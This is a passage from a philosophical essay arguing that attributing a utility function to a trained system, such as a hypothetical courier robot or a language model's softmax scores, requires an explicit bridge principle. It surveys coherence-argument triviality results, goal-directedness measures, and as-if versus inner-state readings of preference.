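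We could divide the outcomes into early, on time and late, but we could also include tolls or crowded pavements, and a fine enough description can make any pattern of choices consistent. Preferring one outcome to another could mean, for example, choosing it more often, giving it a higher internal score or, for a language model, naming it when asked. These criteria may conflict. A model might say that it would rather translate a poem than sort a spreadsheet, and then start on the spreadsheet when it has both.

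A mercury thermometer stops working at about −39 °C, where mercury freezes, and a bridge principle for the robot needs similar limits. It might hold for dry days in the town where the robot trained, but that would not justify using it to answer a question about shutdown. Finally, if a utility function predicts 350 of the year's 365 trips, the other 15 might be slips or might be evidence for another function. An analyst who decides how much error to allow only after seeing the log can keep whichever function she likes.

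A complete bridge principle for the robot might therefore define the system as the network together with the brake. The options would be the two roads, with probabilities from last year's traffic statistics, and the outcomes would be early, on-time and late parcels. The system would prefer one road to the other if it takes that road on more than half of the trips where both are open. The principle would apply on dry days in the training town, and the resulting utility function could fail on at most 5% of those days.

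### The argument that a bridge is needed

The case for requiring a bridge has four premises:

1. Representation theorems are conditionals about preference relations.
2. A network's weights and outputs are not yet a preference relation.
3. To apply a theorem to the network, someone must therefore supply a mapping from its features to such a relation.
4. Different mappings give different verdicts on the same network, and the theorem does not select one of them.

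It follows that the mapping needs support of its own.

Hardly anyone would dispute the premise about theorems, or that weights and outputs are not in themselves a ranking of options. A critic could correctly point out that we can always construct a preference relation from the outputs, but we can construct many, and they don't all satisfy the axioms.

Suppose the town has a third road, which crosses a bridge, and we treat each road as an outcome in itself. When only two roads are open, the robot takes the ring road rather than the centre on 73% of trips, the centre rather than the bridge on 73%, and the ring road rather than the bridge on 88%. If we count the more frequent choice as the preferred one, the robot ranks the ring road first, the centre second and the bridge third, and the utilities 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking. A more cautious analyst, looking at the same trips, might count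 a choice as a preference only when its frequency exceeds 75%, and as indifference otherwise. The robot is then indifferent between the ring road and the centre, and between the centre and the bridge, but prefers the ring road to the bridge. This violates Transitivity, so no utility function represents these preferences.

Moving the boundary can have the same effect. Suppose a more decisive robot has a network that always scores the ring road highest and the bridge lowest, but a leftover rule in its steering firmware sends it over the bridge whenever the centre is closed. The network's ranking is transitive, but the whole robot's choices form a cycle, because it takes the ring road over the centre, the centre over the bridge, and the bridge over the ring road.

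McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, show that even when we know a system's inputs, its outputs and everything it would do, we can generally still attribute beliefs and goals to it in many ways. An attribution consists of an environment that the system supposedly believes it is in and an event that it supposedly wants to bring about. It is permissible if the system's behaviour makes that event as likely as possible in that environment. Every system has at least one permissible attribution, though it may be a trivial one in which the event happens whatever the system does, so all behaviour is optimal. Every deterministic system also has an attribution on which its actual behaviour is the only optimal behaviour. McGregor and colleagues welcome this variety because they regard goals and beliefs as an observer's optional way of describing a system. But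 someone who wants to know what the robot will do in another town needs a reason to use one attribution rather than another.

The argument leaves open whether a good bridge principle exists and how hard it would be to support one. It also covers only attributions that rely on a representation theorem. An engineer who finds stored values inside the robot's network and changes its route by editing them does not need the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, but she still needs evidence to show which internal numbers are the values.

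### Three objections

Some economists would deny that there is a gap between choices and preferences for a bridge principle to close, because they define preferences in terms of choices. For them, "the robot prefers the ring road" just means that it takes the ring road when it could go through the centre. The theorem's preference relation is then a relation between choices, and anyone with a log of the robot's choices can check whether it satisfies the axioms.

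Even if this is the right definition, it fixes only one of the six things. We still need to know which system did the choosing and what else it could have done. A ball that rolls left at a fork in a pipe could have rolled right, so we must either credit the ball with a preference or explain why its movement was not a choice. In the battery example, the robot's deliveries passed Afriat's test only after we had decided that charge was its budget and that more deliveries were better. The definition is also a bridge principle, one that Nagel would have classed as a matter of meaning or convention. Such a principle is easy to support, but defining preference by recorded choices does not predict what the robot would choose in a new town.

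Another complaint is that bridge principles belong to an outdated picture of science. A clockmaker can use the model of an ideal pendulum without any law connecting "point mass" to brass. The clock behaves enough like the model for her purposes, and if it stops, she changes the model. Likewise, a robot could resemble the model of an expected utility maximiser, and it would be unfair to hold decision theory to a stricter standard than mechanics.

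Bridge principles need not be laws, as the complaint says. They can be approximate and can apply to one robot in one town. But Giere requires respects and degrees to be specified, and that means giving the same list, since the respects include the boundary, options, outcomes and preferences, and the degree is the error allowed. The clockmaker can leave all this unsaid because everyone agrees which part of the clock is the bob and how to time its swing. People don't agree on which activity in a network is a ranking of roads. Relying on resemblance alone can also cause large errors. A shipbuilder who did so, and multiplied the model's resistance by its scale, would be wrong by a factor of ten thousand.

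The hardest examples for the argument are programs in which the programmer wrote down the utility function. A simple route planner might contain a table of values for early, on-time and late parcels, a table of probabilities for each road, and a line of code that picks the road with the highest expected utility. The programmer can point to the part of the program that corresponds to each term of the theory without running any experiments.

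Such a planner still needs a bridge, but the bridge is easy to support by tracing how the numbers affect the robot's route. The table's name is irrelevant, since a table called "utility" that no other code reads has nothing to do with what the robot prefers. Even a number that guides every move may not be a utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. For example, a traditional chess program in its simplest form scores positions and picks the move that leads to the best score against the opponent's best replies. It compares scores but never averages them, so the scores only rank positions, like the dispatcher's 3, 2, 1, and any other numbers in the same order would produce the same moves.

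It is usually harder to identify a part of a learned agent that represents its utility function. AlphaZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, combined a hand-written search procedure with a network that learned to estimate the result of a game. At the end of a search, it favoured the move it had explored most often, which was not always the one with the highest estimate. Developers do not write a table of values into a language model.

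### Softmax and random utility

A language model does, however, assign a score, called a logit, to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary at each step. A formula called softmax converts these scores into probabilities, and the software draws the next token at random using these probabilities. If u(i) is the score of token i and τ is a setting called temperature, the probability of token i is exp(u(i)/τ) divided by the sum of exp(u(j)/τ) over all tokens j. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, their probabilities would be 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, and 88% and 12% at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the token with the higher score is almost always chosen.

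*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that this rule is mathematically identical to the random utility model of human choice, which the economist Daniel McFadden developed in the early 1970s. In this model, a commuter's utility for each way of getting to work is the sum of a systematic part, which depends on things like cost and travel time, and a random part, which the economist can't observe. She takes whichever has the higher total that day. Suppose the car has a systematic utility of 2 and the bus 1. She takes the bus only if its random part exceeds the car's by more than 1. If both random parts are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the chance that one exceeds the other by more than x is 1/(1 + exp(x)). For x = 1 this is 27%, the same figure that softmax gives. Temperature multiplies the random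 part, so a higher temperature makes the lower-scoring option more likely to be chosen.

An economist has to estimate the systematic part from many journeys, but Buchanan and Foster can read the corresponding score from a language model with public parameters after running the network once. Estimating a probability of 73% to within three percentage points by sampling would take about 840 answers. If the scores are utilities, this is very convenient, and the architecture seems to supply the bridge principle.

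The identity can't establish that they are utilities. An image classifier typically ends with the same formula. Shown a photo, it might give "cat" a score of 2 and "dog" a score of 1, and so report probabilities of 73% and 27%. McFadden's model fits these figures exactly, with utilities of 2 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", but nobody would conclude that the classifier prefers cats. It gives high scores to labels that were correct for similar photos in training. The model also fits an untrained network with random weights, and a bent coin that lands heads 73% of the time, if we give heads a utility of 1 and tails 0. It fits any list of positive probabilities, because we can use the logarithm of each probability as the utility.

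Nguyen and Frigg's discussion of structure explains why. A grandfather, his daughter and her son, ordered by age, have the same structure as three books ordered by length. The economists Phillips and Newlyn built a machine of pipes and tanks that modeled an economy, but only because its users interpreted the flow of water as a flow of money. Most hydraulic machines don't model anything. Likewise, the softmax identity lets us apply McFadden's mathematics to a network's scores, but it doesn't make those scores anyone's preferences.

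Economists learn something from the softmax formula because they also assume that the commuter's utilities stay the same when her options change. If a train line opens and she values the car and the bus as before, her odds of taking the car instead of the bus must stay the same. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives, and real commuters can violate it. A language model's options are in its prompt, so adding one changes the input and may change every score. Softmax doesn't limit these changes, so to get a testable claim, we have to add the assumption that utilities stay the same from one prompt to the next.

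Buchanan and Foster do add assumptions, and they describe the axioms of choice as restrictions to test rather than "mechanical consequences of the architecture". They assume that a token's score is its utility times a positive constant, plus an amount that is the same for every token in the prompt, and that the constant doesn't vary between prompts. Together with their experimental design, these assumptions form a bridge principle. The system is a single run of the network plus the softmax rule. The options are labels such as A and B, which stand for investments, and the outcomes are the returns and risks that the prompt describes. The gap between two scores measures strength of preference. The conditions are prompts that force a one-token answer, and six indices measure departures from the axioms.

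This bridge could fail in several ways. The score gap between A and B might reflect which letter tends to follow such questions, just as a model completing "The capital of France is" scores "Paris" above "Lyon" because "Paris" is the likelier continuation. Swapping the labels tests for this. Suppose the safer investment gets 73% as option A and 62% as option B, which correspond to score gaps of 1 and 0.5 in its favour. If the effects of content and label simply add up, the content contributes 0.75 and the label A contributes 0.25. If the safer investment had instead fallen to 27% after the swap, the content would have contributed nothing. But even a large content effect might reflect a prediction of what a cautious adviser would write, and swapping the labels cannot rule this out.

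### The free energy principle

Neuroscientists and philosophers have had a similar argument about Karl Friston's free energy principle. Roughly, the principle describes any system that persists as a distinct thing as though it were minimising variational free energy, which is an upper bound on how surprising the system's states are under a statistical model of their causes. Researchers have used the same mathematics to describe neurons, whole brains, developing organisms and social behaviour.

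In *The math is not the territory*, Mel Andrews (2021) traces many of the disputes about the free energy principle to a confusion between a model's structure and its construal, the interpretation that connects the structure to a target. In 1910 Alfred Lotka proposed equations for chemical reactions. In 1926 Vito Volterra used formally equivalent equations to explain why predatory fish had flourished in the Adriatic when fishing almost stopped during the First World War. The equations became a model of fish only through Volterra's construal. Andrews argues that the free energy principle is a structure without a construal, an "empty formalism", and that asking whether it is true is a category mistake. We can ask that only about the particular models people build with it.

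On this view, the principle's emptiness is acceptable, but reification, which means mistaking a feature of the mathematics for a feature of the world, is an error. Mel Andrews gives the example of some proponents' claim that systems are alive if and only if their behaviour entails a certain kind of statistical model. Anyone who describes a system with the free energy principle has already made assumptions that entail such a model, so we learn nothing about living things by finding one. The online essay *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle*, however, rejects the principle as a theory of the brain on the grounds that it is an unfalsifiable tautology, and contrasts it with hypotheses about particular brain circuits, which could be false.

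Friston's *The Physics of 'As If'* points out how often the founding papers on the free energy principle use phrases such as "as if" and "appears to". *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2022) replies to the charge that the principle's supporters confuse a map with its territory, and *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) describes that charge as a general criticism of scientific modelling. The danger is general, but this seems a reason to state how every model, including models of utility, is meant to be interpreted.

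The softmax identity is empty in Mel Andrews's sense, since it fits every list of positive probabilities, and inferring preferences from it alone would be reification. Utility theory with a fixed bridge can be tested, because a system's choices can violate its axioms. When we treated the network and firmware as one system, the decisive robot's choices formed a cycle, so no utility function fitted them. A robot without the leftover rule would have passed the same test. The test depends on holding the bridge fixed, because the cycle rules out a utility function only if taking the ring road counts as the same outcome whether the centre is open or closed.

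## How outcomes are described, and why any behaviour can be made to fit

Engineers give the courier robot three choices, each between two routes whose arrival times are certain. The robot picks early delivery (E) over on-time delivery (T), and on-time over late (L), but late over early. These choices form a cycle, so no utility function over arrival times fits them.

An analyst can still assign the robot a utility function by splitting "late" into two outcomes, "late when early was on offer" and "late when on time was on offer". The robot then ranks the first of these above E, E above T, and T above the second, and the utilities 3, 2, 1 and 0 represent this ranking. This removes the cycle without any change in the robot's behaviour.

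We can describe any set of pairwise choices a robot makes as maximizing utility if we label each outcome with the alternative it was offered against. Three outcomes, for example, become six labelled outcomes, each of which appears in exactly one choice. If we assign a utility of 1 to each labelled outcome the robot picked and 0 to each one it turned down, the robot always picks the option with higher utility.

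### The triviality result

Labelling the alternatives is one way to describe outcomes in more detail. The most detailed description of an outcome is a complete history of everything that ever happens. In a world without chance, a policy produces exactly one history. If that history has utility 1 and all others have utility 0, the policy maximises utility, because no policy can get more than 1. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* concludes that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence.

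The proof also works when chance is involved, with a small change. We assign 1 to a history if the policy might take every action in it at the point where it occurs, and 0 otherwise. The policy always produces such a history, so its expected utility is 1, which is again the maximum. Suppose the robot turns left at a junction if the light is green and right if it is red, and the light is green 70% of the time. The function assigns 1 to "green, left" and "red, right", so the robot's policy has an expected utility of 1, while always turning left would get 0.7. A policy that acts at random also maximises expected utility under its own function, but other policies may tie with it. If it might take any action at any point, every history gets 1, so all policies tie.

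None of this contradicts von Neumann and Morgenstern. Their axioms restrict preferences between lotteries, but allow the outcomes to have any utilities. An agent's preferences between lotteries over histories could still violate the axioms, but we couldn't tell from its behaviour because only one history ever happens.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used the result to argue that fitting a utility function to a system is no evidence that it has a goal, giving the example of a robot that just twitches. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* argues that coherence nonetheless pushes systems towards goals. It describes a utility function that fits such a robot by returning 1 if the robot does what it in fact does in each situation. A robot trying to twitch as much as possible would have a reason to protect its power supply. Shah's robot isn't trying to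 do that, and if it breaks down on Tuesday, its function assigns 1 to the history in which it breaks down then.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell encountered a related difficulty in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) when trying to recover a reward function from behaviour. If the reward is the same everywhere, every policy earns the same total and is therefore optimal, so a constant reward is always among the solutions. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, observe that a constant utility likewise makes every variable in a causal model count as an agent. Describing a variable as an agent in this way yields neither false nor informative predictions.

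Every action is optimal under a constant utility function, so the function can't be used to predict which action the robot will take. The function built from the robot's history singles out the robot's own actions, but writing it down requires already knowing those actions. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, compares explaining behaviour this way to explaining an event by saying that the lady down the street is a witch and did it.

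### When two outcomes count as different

We can't ban redescribing outcomes, because it is sometimes reasonable. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome describes Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. Yet he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains and stay home, but cultured to turn them down for Rome. These preferences form a cycle, but if "home" and "home, as a coward" are different outcomes, Maurice has a ranking that seems sensible.

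Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, compares Maurice with Herb, an investor who wants only a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. Splitting buying Fiat into two outcomes removes Herb's cycle, just as splitting staying at home removed Maurice's. If both redescriptions are legitimate, Transitivity does not rule out any preferences.

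Broome would distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, he would let us draw the distinction but require Herb to be indifferent between the two kinds of Fiat. Either way, someone has to judge which preferences are rational, and consistency alone can't settle that. Filipović shows that these judgements soon become difficult. Suppose Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. It isn't obvious whether feeling silly is a good enough reason to count staying home after refusing as a separate outcome.

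Broome's test is also unsuited to trained systems, because an engineer wants to know which outcomes a robot distinguishes, whether or not it has good reason to. A robot trained where the goal was always the only red object might treat red and blue parcels as different outcomes, even if nobody could justify preferring one to the other.

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, argues that decision theory assumes the description already contains everything relevant to the chooser. The theory isn't meant to judge descriptions, so a separate theory is needed to determine when that assumption holds. Filipović objects that the assumption allows Herb's preferences to count as rational, because he cares a great deal which other share is on offer. But for the robot, the assumption raises the factual question of whether anything in the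 system responds to the offer of an early route, which engineers can investigate.

In *Rational Preference* (1996), James Dreier suggested a way to test whether Maurice's preferences are transitive. If Maurice prefers home without cowardice to Rome, and Rome to the mountains, Transitivity requires him to prefer home without cowardice to the mountains. He can never face that choice, because he considers it cowardly to stay at home when the mountains are on offer. But he can imagine it, and if he would still pick the mountains, his preferences are intransitive. On this view, Transitivity still constrains preferences after we redescribe the outcomes, but some of those constraints concern hypothetical choices.

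Filipović points out that Herb could pass this test by having the matching hypothetical preferences, and that his actual choices would still look just as circular. Mamou objects that people with good reasons can fail it. His Mauricette has the same cycle as Maurice, but her reason is that she gets homesick in Rome when she knows she could have stayed at home. She loves skiing, and nothing in her story suggests that she would prefer home to the mountains, however the two options are described. To judge her fairly, we would have to know which pairing matters to her or test all of them.

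Engineers can test the robot's supposed ranking, which puts late-when-early-was-on-offer above E and E above T. If the ranking is right, the robot should also prefer late-when-early-was-on-offer to T. The engineers could list the early route, withdraw it before the robot moves, and let the robot choose between late and on time. If it now picks late, the offer of an early route seems to affect how it ranks a late parcel. If it picks on time, as it did before, either the redescription is wrong or a withdrawn offer doesn't count as an offer.

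### States and histories

Richard Ngo, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), considers two ways to define outcomes for an agent that acts over time, either as snapshots of the world at an instant or as whole histories. His example is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. A utility function over histories can explain her journey, since she may like round trips. But if outcomes are snapshots, each with a fixed value, and she can stay in any city for free, no utility function explains it, because staying in the city with the highest value is better than leaving and coming back $150 poorer.

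Ngo knows of no theorem that requires utilities to be assigned to snapshots of the world, and he thinks this requirement would rule out reasonable goals. For example, someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. In any given year, the world may contain no record of whether anyone read it the year before, so no snapshot shows whether she succeeded. We could add a reliable record to each snapshot, but a snapshot with a full record of the past contains the same information as a history.

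Snapshots don't rule out the round trip unless we ignore details. When the traveller gets back to San Francisco, she is older, perhaps sunburnt, and remembers the journey, so she is not in the state she left. She can care a great deal about these differences without contradicting any theorem. To show that she is inconsistent, we have to group states by the features people consider important, and the theorems don't specify those groups. Ngo concluded that we should stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and talk instead about goal-directedness, a looser and openly subjective notion from Shah. He later said he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the broad argument.

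His conclusion seems too strong. The theorems don't tell us how to group states, but once we have chosen a grouping, the robot's behaviour can count against it. An analyst who groups parcels by arrival time has made a claim that the robot's next choice could refute.

### Restricting what utility can depend on

We can count how many patterns of choice would refute the claim that a robot maximises a utility function. Three outcomes make three pairs, so a robot that always picks one outcome from each pair can choose in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. Six of these patterns match a ranking of the outcomes, and the other two are cycles. If utility may depend only on arrival time, the two cycles would refute the claim. With five outcomes, only 120 of 1,024 patterns match a ranking, and with ten, about one in ten million does. But if utility may also depend on what else was on offer, every pattern fits some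 utility function, however many outcomes there are.

A restriction of this kind allowed Brown and Young to predict which objects their maze agents would reach, because each object had the same score against every rival. If they had given each object a separate score for each rival, they could have fitted the recorded pairs perfectly but could not have predicted any others.

A restriction on variables may exclude things a system cares about. A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* argues that utilities over world states would leave out human values, since people would prevent suffering in the past if they could. The commenter also rejects a requirement that people be able to understand the function, because an AI that extrapolated the values of octopuses might end up with something alien to us. These are good objections to a restriction that every agent has to satisfy,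 but they have less force against one that an analyst adopts for a single robot and drops if it fails. Filipović favours something similar for people. He would refuse to split outcomes more finely and would accept that Transitivity is required only in some domains.

Jørgensen and colleagues also restrict which systems qualify. A non-trivial agent, in their sense, must change its policy in response to some change in the mechanisms around it. This excludes a robot that twitches in the same way whatever happens. But a constant utility function still fits any system whose policy does change, so we need to restrict the utility function too.

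### Simplicity and planning errors

We could look for the simplest account of the behaviour instead of choosing the variables ourselves. Fernandez calls a system goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as an expected utility maximiser, or something close to one. "Best" can mean the method that takes the least work. We can predict a chess program more easily by thinking about how to win than by working through its code on paper. "Best" can also mean the shortest program that makes the predictions. We could predict the twitching robot with a program that prints "twitch" repeatedly. A program that models the whole world and finds the action with the highest expected utility according to the robot's peculiar utility function would be longer and predict no better.

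A long utility function can pass Fernandez's test if every other way of predicting the behaviour is longer. This addresses another objection from the commenter who raised octopuses, that human values are too complex to fit under a limit on complexity.

Shah replied that the best model depends on who is predicting. Many people can best predict a laptop by supposing it is pursuing a goal, but they needn't worry that laptops will take over the world. Program length depends less on the observer, because changing the programming language changes the length of any description by at most a constant. Another reader pointed out that, in practice, we have to work out what an AI system would do to find out whether a maximiser is the best model of it, and by then we could answer directly whether it would deceive us.

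Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a more serious limitation in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They treat a policy as the output of a planner, which is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. A perfect planner returns the best policy for any reward function, while a flawed one might be hasty or biased. If the courier robot drives into a jammed town centre, it may value early parcels but plan badly, or it may value traffic jams and plan perfectly. To learn the robot's goals, an observer has to separate them from its planning errors.

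For any policy, at least three pairs of planner and reward function produce it:

- a perfect planner, with a reward of 1 for each action that the policy takes and 0 for any other;
- a planner that ignores its reward function and always returns this policy, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a planner that does as badly as possible, with a reward of −1 for each action that the policy takes and 0 for any other.

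None of these is a credible account of a person, but all of them are short. If a planner p and a reward function R together produce a policy π, then a program that runs p on R is a program for π. So K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c for some constant c, where K is the length of the shortest program that describes something. Each pair in the list needs only a program for π and a few more lines, so it is at most a constant longer than the shortest pair that fits. A preference for simplicity therefore can't favour the true pair by more than that constant. The true pair may be much longer than the pairs in the list, because it also has to specify which parts of the behaviour are errors. More observations don't help, since the result holds even when the observer knows the entire policy.

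One reply is that a constant difference in length can still be enough to favour the sensible pair. Suppose the shortest program for a chess engine's moves consists of a search procedure and a score for winning. Each pair in the list must contain that program plus a few extra lines, so the sensible pair is shorter. But the difference is small, and a different programming language might reverse it. The reply also fails for a person or robot whose errors make the sensible pair longer than the policy itself.

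We could count running time as well as length. This penalises the perfect planner in the list, which has to consult the policy to find out what earns a reward and then search for the action that earns it. It doesn't penalise the planner that ignores its reward, because that planner just runs the policy. A planner that ignores its reward is the right description of the twitching robot, which has no goal, but people can be described the same way even though they do have goals.

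Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an observer needs assumptions beyond simplicity and the behaviour itself. Shah and colleagues tested two such assumptions in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). They trained a network to imitate how a demonstrator plans, and assumed either that the demonstrator was close to optimal or that the observer already knew the reward function for some of the tasks. Learning the demonstrator's biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones. However, the network planned less exactly than a conventional algorithm, and this lost more accuracy than learning the biases gained. Evidence from inside a system may also help, since systems with the same policy can compute it differently, but someone still has to decide which part of the system counts as the goal.

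### Measures relative to a class of functions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, make the analyst state her restriction at the start. She chooses a class of candidate utility functions, and their measure is how much better the best candidate predicts the system's actions than guessing does. For one decision among n actions, the score of a policy is

max over U and β of E[log p(a) − log(1/n)]

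Here U ranges over the candidate functions, and E is the average over the situations that arise and the actions a that the policy takes in them. The predicted probability p(a) is proportional to exp(β × the expected utility of a). This is the softmax rule, with β as the inverse temperature. When β is 0, the prediction gives every action the same probability, so the score is never negative. Its maximum is log n.

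Suppose the courier robot makes half of its trips on weekdays and half on Sundays, and the only candidate utility function assigns 1 to E, 0.75 to T and 0 to L. The ring road is then better by 0.15 on weekdays, and the centre by 0.15 on Sundays. With logarithms to base 2, the maximum score for two roads is 1, and a robot that always takes the better road reaches it as β grows without limit. A robot that takes the better road on 80% of trips of each kind scores 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.28. A robot that always takes the ring road scores 0, because any β that improves the predictions for weekdays worsens those for Sundays by more.

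If we add a candidate that assigns 1 to driving on the ring road, that last robot's score rises from 0 to 1. If we admit every function over histories, every robot that doesn't choose at random scores 1, which is the triviality result again.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask how a policy is likelier to have come about. One procedure draws a reward function at random and then picks a near-optimal policy for it. The other draws a policy at random. Their measure is the ratio

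G(π) = P(π | random reward function) / P(π | random policy)

If the robot makes its three pairwise choices at random, each of the eight possible patterns has probability 1/8. If it chooses using a randomly drawn utility for each arrival time, each of the six rankings has probability 1/6 and cycles never occur. The ratio of the second probability to the first is therefore 4/3 for a ranking and 0 for a cycle. With ten outcomes, the ratio for a ranking would be about ten million. But if we draw a separate utility for each combination of outcome and alternative, all eight patterns of the robot's choices are equally likely under both procedures, so the ratio is 1 for every pattern.

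Because the ratio is hard to calculate directly, Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to tell the two kinds of policy apart in 10,000 small random environments. The best clue was how often a policy stayed where it was. Policies that the classifier rated more goal-directed did this less. Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned copies of Meta's language model Llama-2-7B, scoring some on a single random token in each text and others on every token. A classifier that read the models' internal activity could tell the two groups apart, even after training on a different set of maths problems. It had learned to recognise how a model was scored in training, which is weak evidence about whether the model has a goal.

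Both measures depend on the class of functions, so a low score doesn't show that a system has no goals. A robot whose only goal concerned the colour of its parcels would look aimless to an analyst using functions of arrival times alone.

### What a restriction must add

A utility function predicts a new choice only if the values that fit the old choices carry over to it. Suppose another robot picks E over T and T over L. If each outcome keeps one value, this robot will pick E over L. But if the description of each outcome includes the alternative, "early when late was on offer" is a new outcome without a value, and the earlier choices imply nothing about it. A useful restriction must therefore make the same outcomes recur in different choices, and the analyst has to fix their descriptions before she sees the choices she wants to predict. She also has to limit how badly she assumes the system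 plans, because any action fits any values if the planning is strange enough.

For the courier robot, she might require that utility depend only on arrival time and that the robot take the better option at least 95% of the time. If the robot repeats its cycle of choices every time the engineers offer them, no function meets these conditions. She may then let utility depend on whether an early route was available, but she should test the new function on choices she didn't use to fit it, such as the one with the withdrawn route. If it predicts them, she has learned something about what the robot responds to. If she has to add another variable after every surprise, her function will fit all the robot's past choices without predicting future ones.

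## Utility as a summary of choices and utility as an inner state

Suppose the analyst finds a function of arrival times that predicts the courier robot's routes on days she did not use to fit it. She can interpret this function in two ways. On the as-if reading, it only summarises or predicts the robot's choices, whatever produces them. On the inner-state reading, it describes something inside the robot that helps to cause those choices. Okasha (2015) observes in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that economists typically adopt the first reading and philosophers the second.

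### The case for the as-if reading

In 1948 Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage defended expected utility theory by comparing the people it describes to an expert billiard player. The player makes his shots as if he had solved the equations for the ball's path, though he may not know any mechanics. Friedman and Savage claimed only that people "behave as if they calculated and compared expected utility". On this view, the theory could still be right even if nobody does such calculations.

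The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer went further in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). They equated preference with choice. They also held that only choices count as evidence for an economic theory, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. Their definition of preference, quoted in Moscati's *On the recent philosophy of decision theory* (2021), covers choices a person would make if given the opportunity as well as those she has made, so the as-if reading isn't limited to summarising past choices.

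One can hold this view without doubting that minds exist. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, points out that people choose from habit, impulse, obligation and careful calculation, and that researchers have also applied decision theory to rats and pigeons. A theory that leaves the mechanism unspecified can cover all of them, provided that their choices are consistent. It can also cover both the robot that looks up its turns in a table and the one that weighs stored values. Such a theory is useful for large networks because nobody knows in detail how most of them arrive at their outputs.

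But leaving the box closed has a disadvantage. An engineer who knows that a robot uses a table can predict that the fitted function will stop working at the first street corner missing from the table. Someone who knows only the robot's choices has no basis for that prediction. Moscati similarly grants the benefits that Thoma describes, but says that Thoma doesn't weigh them against the benefits of opening the box.

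### The case for the inner-state reading

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 2012 that preferences are "total comparative evaluations", meaning judgements about which option is better given everything the chooser regards as relevant. Preferences combine with beliefs to produce choices, so they can't be the same thing as choices. Other critics of Gul and Pesendorfer note that game theorists need to use preferences over outcomes that a player can't choose, because those outcomes depend on what other players do. The robot might similarly rank a clear junction above a blocked one, though it can never choose between them.

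Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, accuse Gul and Pesendorfer of confusing the evidence for a theory with its content. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Physicists infer electrons from their traces, and few people doubt that electrons exist. There is also no good reason to fix in advance what counts as evidence, since new instruments keep making more things observable. This last point is especially strong for a learned agent, because engineers with access to the network can read every parameter and record its activity at every step. A rule that only choices count as evidence would make them ignore most of what they can measure.

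Dietrich and List also distinguish the mind from the brain and reject attempts to replace psychological explanations with descriptions of neurons. A claim about a network's inner state can therefore be true even if no single unit stores the value of an early parcel. A pattern spread over thousands of units could have the same effect on the robot's choices.

In later work, Dietrich and List argued that we should accept as real whatever our best theories of choice posit. Moscati objects that it isn't settled which theory is best. Some psychologists model choice with simple rules of thumb and no preferences, so the argument would make preferences real on one theory and rules of thumb real on another. A robot that follows the rule "centre on Sundays, ring road otherwise" contains no values for arrival times, even though a utility function fits its log perfectly. The inner-state reading may be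 right about some robots and wrong about others, so we have to examine each one.

### Describing, advising and explaining

Okasha argues that the inner-state reading is better for describing agents, but that we need the as-if reading to say how they ought to choose. The first half seems right, because a description that identifies causes can tell us when behaviour will change. One reason to accept the second half is that, if utilities are just strengths of desire, it isn't obvious why anyone ought to maximise their average. Someone might reasonably prefer a guaranteed good to a gamble with a slightly higher average. The axioms offer a reason to maximise the average, but only for the numbers we construct from her preferences, which needn't match the strengths of her desires.

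Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, use an example to show how little an as-if norm requires. Jones has a glass of aged whisky in front of him. Drinking it would best satisfy his desires, but he prefers to pour it down the sink. A puritanical maximiser of expected utility could have the same preferences, so they satisfy the axioms. To say that Jones is making a mistake, we have to refer to what he actually desires.

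The question about trained systems is mainly descriptive, so Okasha's division would favour the inner-state reading. Thoma rejects that reading even for explaining behaviour. We ordinarily say that someone drank from a mug because she wanted coffee and believed the mug contained some. Decision theory requires much more detailed options, such as coffee in the morning, on a day when she isn't running late, with enough left for her flatmate. If preferences are mental states, she must have evaluated each of these options, and often she hasn't. Thoma would treat the detailed preferences as descriptions of choices and infer the broader desires from their pattern.

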